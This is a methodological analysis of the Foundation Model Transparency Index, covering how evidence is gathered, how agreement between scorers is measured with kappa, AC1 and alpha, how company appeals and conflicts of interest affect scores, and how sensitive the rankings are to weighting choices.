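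The 2023 edition is more worrying because it relied entirely on people. If careful searchers overlooked information on about 13 indicators per company in 2025, the 2023 team probably overlooked some too, and a few of its zeros may be wrong. The agent's weakness with long documents may no longer apply, since Claude 4 dates from May 2025 and models have improved greatly since then.

### Extracting disclosures with language models

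More recent studies have used language models to score documentation or write it. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) audited 26 code generation models for evidence on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing, such as consent, wages and energy use. Its software follows the references in a model's documentation to papers, dataset descriptions and other documents. For each document and aspect, a language model answers five yes-or-no questions and must supply an excerpt to support every "yes". Automatic checks then reject some of the excerpts that don't support the answer. The researchers had people annotate 230 document-aspect pairs to evaluate the model's judgements.

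The average score was 1.77 out of 5 when the audit covered only model cards and 2.82 when it included the linked documents. An existing tool listed the energy use of OLMo 2, an open model, as missing, even though the tool had identified the paper that reports the figure, 131 megawatt-hours. The choice of sources also reversed the apparent trend between releases. Model cards alone showed 14 large declines and 7 large improvements, while the fuller set of documents showed 7 large declines and 16 large improvements.

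A linked document may describe a different model or version from the one being scored. Xu and colleagues found several such mismatches and recommend that developers state which version each document covers. An index could likewise record which version each document covers in cases like BLOOMZ and Granite.

*AI Transparency Atlas* used a cheaper and looser method. Mamirov and colleagues ran automated web searches and had three language models label each topic as detailed, mentioned or absent by majority vote. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. xAI scored about 80%, among the best providers, whereas the FMTI gave it 14 out of 100. The scoring method may not explain the gap, since the two projects measured different things. Safety evaluations and critical risks make up 45% of the Atlas score, and the Atlas researchers reviewed a newer Grok model. Still, a gap this large is a good reason to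 check a sample of automated scores by hand before publishing a ranking.

Language models can also write the documentation. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, generated cards for 48 models from the material in each model's repository. More than half of the cards were fully correct, and most of the remaining errors were minor. Generated cards may be accurate enough to help a scorer find the right document, but they shouldn't count as evidence, because one invented figure could earn a company a point for something it never disclosed.

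### What to publish

The FMTI team has published much of what another group would need to repeat its searches, including the 2023 keywords and starting lists and the 2025 agent's instructions. A complete record would contain:

- every company the team considered, how it responded and why it did or didn't get a score;
- the exact flagship version, who chose it and when, and the version that each piece of evidence describes;
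- the closing date for evidence, and whether each fact was public before the company took part;
- the sites, keywords and languages searched and the number of results read, including for searches that found nothing;
- an archived copy of every source;
- for an AI agent, the model version, instructions, search limits and full output, with a note of which findings people rejected.

Archived copies matter more than search terms, because search engines change their rankings and companies edit their pages. But when an indicator scores 0, there is no document to archive, so readers need the record of unsuccessful searches to see where the team looked and try somewhere else.

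## Measuring agreement between scorers

Once the evidence for a company is complete, the FMTI team has two scorers decide whether each disclosure meets its criterion, and it publishes how often they agreed. With only one scorer, nobody could tell how many decisions depended on that person's reading of the rules.

### How double scoring works

In 2023, each scorer recorded a score of 0 or 1, the documents supporting it and a written justification comparing the evidence with the criterion. After the scorers settled any disagreement, the team merged their sources and justifications into one record. From 2024, both scorers worked from the same report on each company.

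Stanford CRFM found that scorers in 2023 usually disagreed because one had overlooked relevant information or because the two had interpreted a criterion slightly differently. The written records help distinguish these causes. If the scorers cite different documents, one has probably missed something. If they cite the same passage and still disagree, the criterion is probably unclear, and the team can clarify it for every company at once.

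| Edition | Pairs scored twice | Disagreements | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,000 | 148 | 85.2% |
| 2024 | 1,400 | 206 | 85.3% |
| 2025 | 1,300 | 138 | 89.4% |

Switching to company reports in 2024 barely changed the agreement rate, although *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* presented direct answers from companies as a way to make scoring less subjective. The rate rose by about four percentage points in 2025, when the team rewrote most of the indicators and added sample answers. That rise is roughly three times its standard error, treating the pairs as independent, so it is unlikely to be chance. Clearer criteria are a plausible cause, but the 2025 edition also covered different companies and had a lower share of passing scores, which can make agreement easier.

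### Correcting for chance

Two scorers who never read the evidence would still agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let *p*ₒ be the observed agreement rate and *p*ₑ the rate expected by chance. If one scorer gives a 1 on a share *p*₁ of the pairs and the other on a share *p*₂, and their scores are otherwise unrelated, they will agree on a share

*p*ₑ = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

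The first term is the chance that both give a 1, and the second is the chance that both give a 0. The most that scorers could achieve beyond chance is 1 − *p*ₑ, and what they did achieve is *p*ₒ − *p*ₑ. Kappa is the ratio of the two:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Stanford CRFM published a kappa of 0.67 for 2023 alongside the 85.2% agreement rate. Solving the formula for chance agreement gives

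*p*ₑ = (0.852 − 0.67) / (1 − 0.67) = 0.55

So random scoring would have produced agreement on about 55% of the pairs, and the scorers achieved about two thirds of the possible improvement over that. Chance agreement would be 55% if each scorer gave a 1 on about 34% of the pairs. The agreed scores averaged 36 before companies replied, slightly more than 34. This suggests that somewhat more than half of the disputes ended in a 1, which fits the fact that the team usually rounded a half-point up. This inference is rough because the published kappa is rounded.

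Wan and colleagues give only the agreement rate for 2025, so kappa has to be estimated from the share of first scores that were 1. They report that scores rose by an average of 9.71 points after companies replied. No whole number of points divided by 13 companies gives 9.71, but 68 points divided by seven does, so the average probably covers only the seven companies that wrote their own reports. Subtracting 68 from the final total of 529 leaves 461 points out of 1,300, or about 35%. Assuming that both scorers gave a 1 on 35% of the pairs, chance agreement is 0.35² + 0.65² = 0.545, and

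κ = (0.894 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545) = 0.77

If the other six companies also gained points, the share was lower. At 31%, kappa would be 0.75. For 2024, any share between 45% and the final 58% gives a kappa of 0.70 or 0.71. Agreement therefore improved in 2025 even after correcting for chance.

Stanford CRFM described the 2023 result as "substantial agreement", a label from a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch published in 1977. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* gives the scale's ranges as 0.41 to 0.60 for moderate agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 for substantial and anything higher for almost perfect. Landis and Koch acknowledged that these boundaries were arbitrary.

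The labels are also easy to misapply. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using a method inspired by the FMTI. Two of the four authors also lead the FMTI. Their two scorers agreed on 363 of 480 company-indicator pairs (75.6%), which the paper also calls substantial. But the final scores averaged 53%. If the first scores had the same average, the scorers would agree about 50% of the time by chance, and kappa would be about 0.51, which is only moderate on the Landis and Koch scale.

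The lower agreement is understandable. Wang and colleagues took their indicators word for word from the companies' commitments, some as vague as a promise to advance privacy, and they developed detailed criteria as disagreements came up during scoring.

### When most scores are 0

Raw agreement overstates reliability most when nearly all the scores are the same. Midjourney scored 14 out of 100 in 2025. Two scorers who each gave it 14 points on randomly chosen indicators would agree on 76% of the indicators on average, because most of their zeros would coincide.

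Kappa removes this advantage but can then look surprisingly low. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, compared several measures on constructed data, including these two sets of 100 decisions:

| | Balanced answers | Skewed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both scorers answer yes | 40 | 80 |
| Both scorers answer no | 45 | 5 |
| The scorers disagree | 15 | 15 |
| Agreement rate | 85% | 85% |
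| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Statisticians call the low kappa in the skewed case a paradox, but it is also a useful warning that the scorers agreed well on the common answer and badly on the rare one. Of the 25 "no" answers they gave between them, only 10 had a matching "no" from the other scorer. In a transparency index, the rare answer is usually the 1, which earns a company a point.

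The statistician Kilem Gwet designed AC1 to avoid the paradox. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement on a yes-or-no question as

*p*ₑ = 2π(1 − π)

where π is the average share of 1s that the two scorers gave. This can't exceed 0.5, and it falls as the scores become more skewed, whereas kappa's version rises. The reasoning behind AC1 is that scorers only agree by chance on cases where they are guessing, and that a very lopsided set of answers is a sign that they rarely had to guess.

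AC1 can be high even when scorers ignore the evidence. Suppose two careless scorers each independently give a 1 to a random 10% of indicators and a 0 to the rest. On average, they will agree on 82% of indicators. Kappa will be 0, which is correct because they ignored the evidence, but AC1 will be 0.78. If a team reports only AC1, readers therefore have to trust that its scorers were not giving zeros by default.

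The choice of measure can also change the verbal label. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one pair of clinicians diagnosing a personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757, which are "moderate" and "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale. But *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that AC1 and kappa values aren't comparable and that the Landis and Koch labels aren't appropriate for AC1. It would therefore be misleading to call the 2025 index's agreement "almost perfect" on the basis of its estimated AC1 of 0.81.

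Krippendorff's alpha solves a different problem. It compares the observed disagreement *D*ₒ with the disagreement expected by chance *D*ₑ:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

With two scorers, yes-or-no answers and no missing scores, alpha is almost the same as kappa (0.67 for the 2023 index) and just as sensitive to skew. Its advantage is that it also works when different people score different companies, when some scores are missing and when a scale has several levels. On such a scale, it can treat a gap of one level as less serious than a gap of three.

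*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) needed that flexibility because the pairs of people who double-scored items varied. Sixteen volunteers graded how thoroughly developers and outside researchers had reported evaluations of AI models. Alpha was 0.75 for reports published at a model's release and 0.83 for later ones. Of the 390 double-scored items, 85.4% received identical grades and 96.2% received grades within one level of each other.

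For a binary index, the most readable addition to kappa is a pair of percentages, one for the 1s and one for the 0s. Each is the chance that when one scorer gave that score, the other did too. The table gives estimates of both for the FMTI, assuming the two scorers gave equal numbers of 1s.

| Edition | Assumed share of 1s | Kappa | AC1 | Agreement on 1s | Agreement on 0s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
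| 2023 | 34% | 0.67 (published) | 0.73 | 78% | 89% |
| 2024 | 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 85% | 85% |
| 2025 | 35% | 0.77 | 0.81 | 85% | 92% |

In 2023, the two scorers agreed on 85.2% of scores overall, but when one thought that a company had earned a point, the other disagreed more than a fifth of the time.

### Agreement by domain

A single rate for the whole index can also hide frequent disagreement in one domain, which matters to someone who relies on, say, the downstream scores. The 2025 edition had 442 upstream pairs and 858 others. Upstream zeros were often easy to score because several companies disclosed almost nothing. If the scorers disagreed on only 5% of the upstream pairs, the published total of 138 disagreements would mean they disagreed on 13.5% of the rest.

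Even the same agreement rate would have a different meaning in each domain. Here is what kappa would be if the scorers had agreed on 89.4% of the pairs in all three, using the final shares of 1s as an approximation:

| Domain | Share of 1s | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 27% | 61% | 0.73 |
| Model | 46% | 50% | 0.79 |
| Downstream | 49% | 50% | 0.79 |

The difference would have been larger in 2023, when companies earned only 22.5% of the upstream points. If the agreement rate had been 85.2% in every domain, kappa would have been 0.58 upstream and 0.70 in the other two domains.

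Outsiders can't calculate the real agreement figures from the files the team describes as public. The Foundation Model Transparency Index repository lists the indicators, the score on each indicator, the company reports and the charts, but not the two scorers' separate first scores. Wang and colleagues also release final scores with justifications.

If the team still has each scorer's first scores, publishing them would take one extra spreadsheet column per scorer. In *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026), a panel rated software vendors from 1 to 10 on nine dimensions, but the researchers did not keep each rater's scores, so they could not calculate any measure of agreement between raters.

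### An error bar for the total

The disagreement rate gives a rough idea of how much a company's total might change if the team repeated the scoring. In 2025 the scorers disagreed on 138 pairs across 13 companies, an average of 10.6 per company. Suppose that the team had settled each dispute by tossing a coin. One toss has a variance of 0.25 points, so the standard deviation of a company's total would be

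√(10.6 × 0.25) = 1.6 points

The gap between two companies' totals depends on both sets of tosses, so its standard deviation would be √2 times that of a single total, or 2.3 points. About 95% of the time, a total would fall within 3.2 points of its average, and a gap would fall within 4.5 points of its average.

Google scored 41 and Amazon 39. If those were the average results over repeated coin tosses, Amazon would finish ahead about 14% of the time and the two would tie another 12%. DeepSeek led Meta by 32 to 31, but Meta would finish ahead about 26% of the time and the two would tie another 16% (calculated with a normal approximation). The tosses would reverse Anthropic's five-point lead over Google less than 1% of the time.

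First place was less certain in 2023, when Meta beat Hugging Face by 54 to 53. If coin tosses had settled the 14.8 disputed indicators per company, the gap would have had a standard deviation of 2.7 points, and Hugging Face would have come first about 29% of the time.

An index with fewer indicators has wider error bars. Wang and colleagues' scorers disagreed on an average of 7.3 of 30 indicators per company. This gives a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points for a company's score and 6.4 for the gap between two companies' scores. Their top three companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored within 6.6 points of one another.

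These calculations assume that every company had the same number of disputes. They also use the scorers' initial disagreements to estimate uncertainty in the final scores, although companies supplied more information before those scores were set. A count of disputes for each company would give a better estimate.

The true error could be smaller because the scorers settle disputes by discussion, not at random. If one of them has found a document that the other overlooked, the right answer is usually obvious once both have read it. If discussion produced the right score in 90% of disputes, the standard deviation of a total would fall from 1.6 points to about 1.0. Some disagreements also affect several companies equally. A strict reading of one criterion may lower each of their totals by a point, which leaves the gaps between them unchanged.

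The standard deviation could also be larger, because the calculation treats every score the two scorers agreed on as correct. Both belong to the team that wrote the criteria and may share its assumptions. If they were both wrong on 3% of those scores, and the errors were independent, the standard deviation would rise to about 2.3 points. Errors in the same direction would be worse, shifting the total by nearly three points without adding any visible disagreement.

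Missing evidence is probably the most important shared error. If both the team and its AI agent overlooked a piece of evidence in 2025, neither scorer saw it, and they could agree on a 0 that the company did not deserve.

### Should the published score show the disagreement?

The EleutherAI critics demanded error bars or lower scores because they considered disagreement informative, and the index loses that information when it publishes only the settled result. They also wanted the team to calibrate its scores across models.

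Research in another field supports their view that some disagreements are not mistakes. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), three experts rated AI responses, and only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the responses. The rest came from disagreement and measurement error. When one expert gave a high rating, others tended to give a low one, because they had different principles about what AI should do in mental health care. The experts agreed least on professional boundaries and ethical disclaimers. An average or negotiated score would have hidden their dispute about what counts as a good response.

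FMTI scorers have a narrower job, and consensus has advantages there. A company either disclosed its carbon emissions or didn't, so there is no reason to publish an error bar because one scorer missed a page of a technical report. Discussion also produces a single score and justification, which a company can contest point by point. If the company received two conflicting justifications, it wouldn't know which objection to answer.

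Consensus works less well for vague criteria. Both scorers endorse the final score after a discussion, but one may have given in because the other was more senior or more stubborn. The published 1 or 0 then looks as certain as any other. Wang and colleagues included all four authors in each discussion, not only the two scorers. This may limit one person's influence, though the two authors who lead the FMTI might carry extra authority.

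The team could keep its consensus scores and still meet most of the critics' demand. It would publish both first scores next to the final one and label each disagreement as overlooked evidence, an unclear criterion or unclear disclosure. An error bar could then exclude the disagreements caused by overlooked evidence. If half of the 10.6 disagreements had that cause, the standard deviation of a company's total would be 1.2 points. The team could also use the same data to find the indicators that cause the most disagreements and rewrite them before the next edition.

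Giving half a point whenever scorers disagree on an indicator would average their first scores and so preserve their mistakes. An error bar does not change the total, and readers can use it to judge how seriously to take a one-point lead.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Agreement between scorers measures reliability, meaning whether another scorer would give the same result. It does not measure validity, which is whether the result is correct. Shankar and Bangdiwala explain that researchers can measure validity by comparing a rater with a gold standard, such as a definitive medical test. Transparency scores can't be checked this way because transparency has no gold standard.

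It's easy to make an index reliable by asking trivial questions. Two people who count the pages in each company's technical report would agree almost perfectly, but the page count would be a poor measure of transparency. Binary scores and narrow criteria can raise agreement in a similar way if the designers pass over important questions in favor of ones that are easier to check.

Scorers can also agree because a company's reputation influences their judgements on separate indicators, which psychologists call a halo effect. Suppose two scorers ignored the evidence and gave each company its final 2025 total, such as 95 points for IBM and 14 for xAI, on indicators that each scorer chose at random. They would agree on 62% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.22 (calculated from the published totals). That is far below the estimated 0.77, so reputation alone can't explain the scorers' agreement, but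 it could have contributed to it. Hiding company names could reduce this effect for some indicators, although the disclosures often make the company obvious.

The dispute over BLOOMZ shows how much scores can differ when two groups interpret the questions differently. The EleutherAI critics' score of 85% was 32 points above the FMTI team's, or about 17 times the standard deviation of 1.9 points that coin tosses would produce for a 2023 total. The groups disagreed about plain facts as well as about questions that don't apply to a research model. For instance, the critics complained that the team had marked BLOOMZ as not disclosing who owned the computers used to train it, although the answer was in the model's research paper. The critics' score can't be treated as the correct one either.

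Scorers from outside the team would be a better test. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* mentions this possibility for future editions in a footnote, but two team members again did the scoring in 2025. Outsiders could score a random sample of 260 pairs, a fifth of the 2025 edition, which would be enough to estimate their agreement with the team to within about four percentage points. They should work only from the published criteria and search for some of the evidence themselves, because if they are just given the team's files, they will miss any evidence the team missed.

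## Letting developers contest their scores

Two scorers can both give a 0 because they missed the same page, and the company is most likely to notice the error. The FMTI team has therefore shown companies their draft scores in every edition and heard their objections before publishing. This process began in 2023 as a check for mistakes, but by 2025 it had become a negotiation that raised the average participant's score by almost ten points.

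### What companies could contest

In 2023, Stanford CRFM sent leaders at each of the ten companies a description of the index, the definitions of the 100 indicators and the company's 100 scores, each with its sources and a written justification. Companies had two business weeks to reply. The September closing date for evidence still applied, so a company couldn't gain a point by publishing something new. The team promised to keep the correspondence private and encouraged companies to publish their own responses to the index.

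In 2024 the team dropped the ban on new information. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* describes several weeks of emails and video meetings in which companies could explain an answer or add to it. Each company then checked its report and approved its release. In 2025 the team again sent every company a score and justification for all 100 indicators.

| Edition | Time to reply | What could change a score | Published result |
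|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Two business weeks | Information already public at the closing date | 10 replied; 8 contested an average of 8.75 scores and gained an average of 1.25 points |
| 2024 | Several weeks | Clarifications and new disclosures | New information on 16.6 indicators per company, counted over the whole process |
| 2025 | One week for a first reply, then further discussion | Clarifications and new disclosures | Updates on an average of 18.9 indicators; average gain of 9.71 points |

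### How far the scores moved

Eight companies contested their scores in 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Hugging Face, Inflection, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI. Together they raised 70 objections and gained 10 points (calculated from the published averages). Stanford CRFM reports that the objections often revealed a misunderstanding of an indicator or of the team's reasoning, which led the team to improve its definitions and justifications.

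The 2024 figure of 16.6 indicators counts everything that companies made public during the process, including in the reports they wrote before they saw any scores. The 2024 paper doesn't give the scores from before the companies replied, so readers can't tell how much the response phase added. The 14 companies disclosed 233 new pieces of information, of which roughly 199 earned a point (calculated from the average gain of 14.2 points). OpenAI's only new disclosure was an explanation that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was inaccurate. At AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, new information supplied about half of the final score.

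Wan and colleagues don't specify which companies their 2025 averages cover, but the average gain of 9.71 points most likely covers the seven that Stanford CRFM (2025) lists as having submitted reports. A total gain of 68 points across seven companies gives 9.71, but no whole-number total gives that average across 13 companies, or across nine (the seven plus Anthropic and DeepSeek, which also replied). The nearest possible averages for nine are 9.67 and 9.78. The average of 18.9 updates is possible with seven, nine or 13 companies, so it doesn't show which group was used.

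If that reading is correct, the seven companies averaged 44.4 points before they replied and 54.1 afterwards. The other six averaged 25.0 in the final scores. If those six gained nothing from replying, the response phase produced a third of the final gap between the two groups. AI21 Labs gained the most, rising 19 points from 47, one point above Anthropic's final score, to 66.

The average gain is also about six times the 1.6-point standard deviation that would result from settling scorers' disagreements by coin toss. In 2025, taking part in the response phase could therefore change a company's total far more than how those disagreements were settled.

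### Three reasons for a changed score

A score can rise because the team corrects a scorer's error, because it clarifies a criterion or because the company publishes something new.

Only the first of these is evidence about reliability. If a scorer overlooked a page and the company sends the link, the evidence and the criterion haven't changed, so the original 0 was wrong. The 2023 rules came closest to isolating such errors, because new information didn't count. The eight companies that objected together had about 505 zeros in the draft, and their net gain of 10 points is 2% of that number (calculated from the published totals). Some of that gain may have come from clarifications.

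The true error rate among the zeros could still be higher than 2%, because companies don't catch every mistake. According to the 2024 paper, the team's 2023 search sometimes found evidence for a point in documents that the company didn't think met the criterion.

If a developer's objection leads the team to clarify a criterion, the team has to recheck the other companies' scores on it. Suppose Meta persuaded the team that GPU-hours should count as an amount of hardware. Meta's original 0 would have been correct under the old reading, but the new reading would apply to every company. Wan and colleagues note that a small number of the 2025 changes came from standardizing criteria across companies, so the team does at least some of this rechecking.

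When a score changes from 0 to 1 because a company has published something new, both scores were correct when given. Such changes are arguably the purpose of the index. In their study of voluntary commitments, Wang and colleagues found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing by the end of 2024 about how they protect their model weights from theft. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed such measures, and Wan and colleagues attribute the better result to new disclosures that the index prompted. The two studies scored different companies on different criteria, so the comparison is only rough.

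Some evidence from outside AI also suggests that indices influence companies. The 2024 paper cites Lauren Kogen's study of the 2018 Ranking Digital Rights index. Kogen read the organisation's internal documents, interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, among others, and concluded that the index had a clear influence.

The published 2025 average mixes all three kinds of change. The draft would have been wrong on about one score in ten for these seven companies if every gain had corrected a scorer's error, but it could have had no errors if every gain had come from new information. If both averages cover the same seven companies, about half of the 2025 updates earned a point, compared with one in seven objections in 2023. This suggests that new information was the main cause of the gains, although the team also rewrote most of the indicators between 2023 and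 2025.

### Why appeals push scores up

A company has good reason to contest a 0 and no reason to report a point that it didn't deserve. Suppose two companies both deserve 40 points. The scorers wrongly deny each company two points and wrongly award it two others, so both draft scores are 40. The first company objects, recovers its two points and finishes with 42. The second doesn't reply and stays at 40. The appeal corrects two errors but makes the first company's total less accurate and creates a gap between two equally transparent companies.

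The 2023 scorers tended to round half-points up, which makes this worse. Undeserved points may have been more common than undeserved zeros, but developers looked only for undeserved zeros in the response phase.

Replying also takes staff time. The EleutherAI critics called the index a "mostly pay-to-win game", in which a company can hire people to write something for every item on the list while a small research group can't. A one-week deadline for first replies favours companies with somebody free to answer.

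The 2025 results only partly support this charge. AI21 Labs, a startup, gained more than Amazon, Google or Meta. Large companies have more staff, but they also have more people who must approve a disclosure. The 2024 paper reports that coordinating lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives was a major obstacle, especially at large companies. So willingness to disclose probably matters more than the number of employees. But a company that never replies can't recover points the scorers missed.

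### The BLOOMZ dispute

The most detailed public challenge to any FMTI score came from outside the response phase. In October 2023 the index gave BLOOMZ 53 points under Hugging Face's name. Hugging Face had seen its draft scores and contested some, but a much wider group had developed BLOOMZ. The critics point out that only four of the BLOOMZ paper's 19 authors were affiliated with Hugging Face, compared with three each from EleutherAI and Yale.

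Nathan Lambert, SE Gyges, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron, who declared their ties to the project, published their critique on 26 October. They accused the scorers of missing several pieces of evidence:

- The BLOOMZ research paper, linked at the start of the model's documentation, names the owner of the computers used for training.
- The model card links to extensive documentation of the data, including the fine-tuning data.
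- The model's licence sets out what users may and may not do with it. The critics counted at least seven points that the team had wrongly withheld on questions of this kind.

They blamed the team's reliance on keyword searches.

Some of these complaints allege scoring mistakes, while others dispute the criteria. If the paper names the owner of the computers and the scorers gave a 0, they made a mistake. Whether a licence counts as a policy on users and model behaviour is a question about the criterion, as is whether a research project should have to state that it stores no user data. BLOOMZ lost another seven points on the user-data issue, by the critics' count. If those two groups of seven don't overlap, they account for 14 of the 32 points between the team's score and the critics' 85%. The rescoring therefore doesn't show that the scorers misread a third of the evidence.

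The complaint about data can explain only a few points. BLOOMZ earned six of the ten points in the data group, more than any other model. Three of the four it missed were for data creators, copyright status and licences, on which every company scored 0.

The critics also made mistakes. In what appears to be the earlier version of their critique, published in Lambert's newsletter, Lambert and colleagues gave BLOOMZ 87% and wrote that the index did not reward releasing model weights. In the version on EleutherAI's blog, they gave it 85% and acknowledged that they had overlooked a point for full access to the model.

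In the newsletter version, the critics also objected that BLOOMZ lost points for not disclosing the pay and location of its data workers, a small group of named individuals. But BLOOMZ earned six of the seven labour points (86%), so it can't have lost points for both pay and location. The blog version leaves out this passage. The critics, like a company in the response phase, had a stake in the score and little reason to look for points that BLOOMZ didn't deserve.

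The critics quote some replies from the index's makers. Lambert also reported that Shayne Longpre, one of the makers, had privately acknowledged flaws in the method and explained that the team had chosen to act on transparency despite them. This is Lambert's account, and Longpre may have meant something milder.

Neither the 2024 paper nor the 2025 paper answers the list of alleged errors. The 2024 paper defends explicit disclosure using the example of hardware ownership, but this doesn't address the critics' complaint that the BLOOMZ paper does state who owns the hardware.

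The team appears not to have changed BLOOMZ's score. The 2024 paper gives Hugging Face's new entry, StarCoder, 85 points and describes this as a rise of 32, which still puts BLOOMZ at 53, though it names both BigScience and Hugging Face as BLOOMZ's developers. The team should have checked each factual complaint and published the answers, since a link to the right page would settle most of them.

### Conflicts of interest

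The team negotiates scores with companies in private, so readers need to know about its own ties to them. Four of the eight authors of the 2025 paper declare no affiliation with any company in the index. The paper lists these ties for the others and for the institutions that house the project:

| Person or institution | Declared tie |
|---|---|
| Kevin Klyman | Started a role at Google in October 2025 |
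| Shayne Longpre | Interned at Google in 2022 and 2024 |
| Sayash Kapoor | Worked at Meta until December 2020 |
| Percy Liang | Postdoctoral researcher at Google, 2011–12; consultant at Microsoft, 2018–23; co-founder of Together AI, an AI company outside the index |
| Stanford CRFM and Stanford HAI | Relationships with many of the scored companies, including partnerships with Google and IBM |

Klyman's move to Google is the most sensitive item because it came so soon after the response phase. Wan and colleagues state that all the scores were final before Klyman joined Google, that Klyman then left the project and that Rishi Bommasani independently reviewed Klyman's contributions. These are sensible precautions, and nothing in the paper suggests that the move affected Google's score. However, people usually discuss a job before they start it, and Wan and colleagues don't say when those discussions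 began or whether Klyman helped to score Google. Having someone with no ties to Google rescore its file would have removed the doubt with little extra work.

The institutional partnerships are harder to deal with, because a whole research centre can't recuse itself. IBM is a partner and also has the highest score in the index's history. Wan and colleagues state that the relationships did not affect the scoring. Readers can check this by comparing IBM's published answers with the criteria.

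The paper's conflict-of-interest statement omits two other connections that appear elsewhere in the paper. Bommasani helped to write the EU's Code of Practice, according to a footnote, and the paper compares the scores of companies that signed the code with those that didn't. Nestor Maslej co-wrote Stanford's *AI Index 2025* with Yoav Shoham, according to the reference list, and Shoham is thanked in the paper as a contact at AI21 Labs. Neither connection involves working for a scored company, and such links are common in a small field. But the team promises in the statement to take an expansive view of conflicts, so both belong there.

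### Making appeals fairer

The simplest improvement would be to publish each company's first score next to its final one. The 2023 chart in *How Transparent Are Foundation Model Developers?*, a post by team members on AI as Normal Technology, shows only the scores after the team had dealt with the companies' objections. In 2025 Google finished two points ahead of Amazon, but readers can't tell whether it was ahead before the two companies replied.

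The EleutherAI critics wanted a public log of every score change, with the arguments and the name of the person who approved it. Contrary to their claim, the 2023 paper does report how much scores changed, but only as averages, which don't show which companies gained or why. A useful log entry would contain the old and new scores, a link to the evidence and one of three reasons: scorer's error, clarified criterion or new information. The team could publish this without releasing private emails.

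Readers could then separate what a company had already disclosed from what it disclosed because of the index. The 2024 paper did this for total scores, with a chart that splits each company's total into points from old information and points from new information. The 2025 paper has no such chart.

Ranking Digital Rights sends companies their preliminary results and considers their feedback. Its researchers then compare the results on each indicator across all the companies a second time before finalising the scores. This is a good way to handle clarified criteria because a more generous reading is less likely to help only the company that asked for it.

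The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index collects much of its input from companies before grading, through a questionnaire whose answers go to the expert panel with the other evidence. If companies could give input only at that stage, they would have less room to bargain over grades, but they would also be unable to correct an expert who misread an answer.

To counter the upward bias, the team needs to recheck some of the points it has awarded. It could draw ten at random from each company's file, or 130 across 13 companies, and give them to people who had not scored them. If 5% of awarded points were undeserved, the sample would contain six or seven of them on average, enough to distinguish a minor problem from a serious one. Every company should face the same number of checks, whether or not it appeals, so that the checks don't discourage companies from reporting real mistakes.

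Outsiders can also challenge points that a company received and would not question itself. The EleutherAI critics, for example, objected to the points GPT-4 received for methods and basic model facts. Rival companies might do the same if they could see the evidence before the scores became final. The team could accept challenges from anyone for a month after publication and record the outcomes in the same log. This would have let the BLOOMZ critics submit their spreadsheet.

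## Testing whether the ranking holds

Google finished fifth in 2025 with 41 points and Amazon sixth with 39. Those totals depend on one list of questions, one set of weights and one way of combining the answers, and other reasonable choices would have put Amazon ahead. A sensitivity analysis recalculates the ranking under each alternative and records which places change.

Wan and colleagues don't report a sensitivity analysis in the main text of the 2025 paper, but outsiders can do much of the analysis themselves. Stanford CRFM lets anyone reuse the index's data, and the percentages in the paper are enough for most of the calculations.

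### The procedure

The standard method comes from work on indices that rank countries, in particular Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola (2005), in *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment*. The OECD handbook, which Nardo, Saisana and colleagues (2005) first issued as a working paper, recommends it too. For a transparency index, the steps are:

1. List the choices that a reasonable designer could have made differently, such as which indicators to include, how to score partial answers, how to weight the topics and how to combine them.
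2. Write down the defensible options for each choice and give each option a probability.
3. Pick one option at random for every choice at once, then recalculate all the scores and ranks.
4. Repeat this several thousand times.
5. Report each developer's median rank and the range that contains, say, 90% of its ranks.
6. Work out which choices caused most of the movement.

Specialists call the first five steps uncertainty analysis and reserve "sensitivity analysis" for the sixth.

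A designer should vary the choices together, because two changes that leave the ranking of two companies unchanged separately can reverse it in combination, as happens with Google and Amazon. Suppose the designer is unsure whether to weight indicators equally or groups of indicators equally, and whether to leave out the four groups with fewer than four indicators. The table gives Google's lead over Amazon in points out of 100 (calculated from the published results).

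| | Indicators count equally | Groups count equally |
|---|---|---|
| All 19 groups | +2.0 | +1.3 |
| The 15 larger groups only | 0 | −2.8 |

Neither change puts Amazon ahead by itself, but making both gives it a lead of almost three points.

The sixth step divides the variance of the results among the choices. If *Y* is the result and *X* is one of the choices, the share that *X* explains by itself is

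*S* = Var(E[*Y* | *X*]) / Var(*Y*)

The numerator is the variance of the average results under each option. In the table, Google leads Amazon by an average of 1.7 points with all the groups and trails by 1.4 without the small ones, so whether to include them explains 70% of the variance. Weighting explains 22%, and the interaction between the two choices explains the remaining 8%. A designer who wanted to settle the order of Google and Amazon should therefore think hardest about the small groups.

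### Reweighting the 2025 scores

If the 15 larger groups in the paper's chart count equally, Amazon passes Google, 42% to 40%, and Meta passes DeepSeek, 37% to 33%. The top four companies keep their places.

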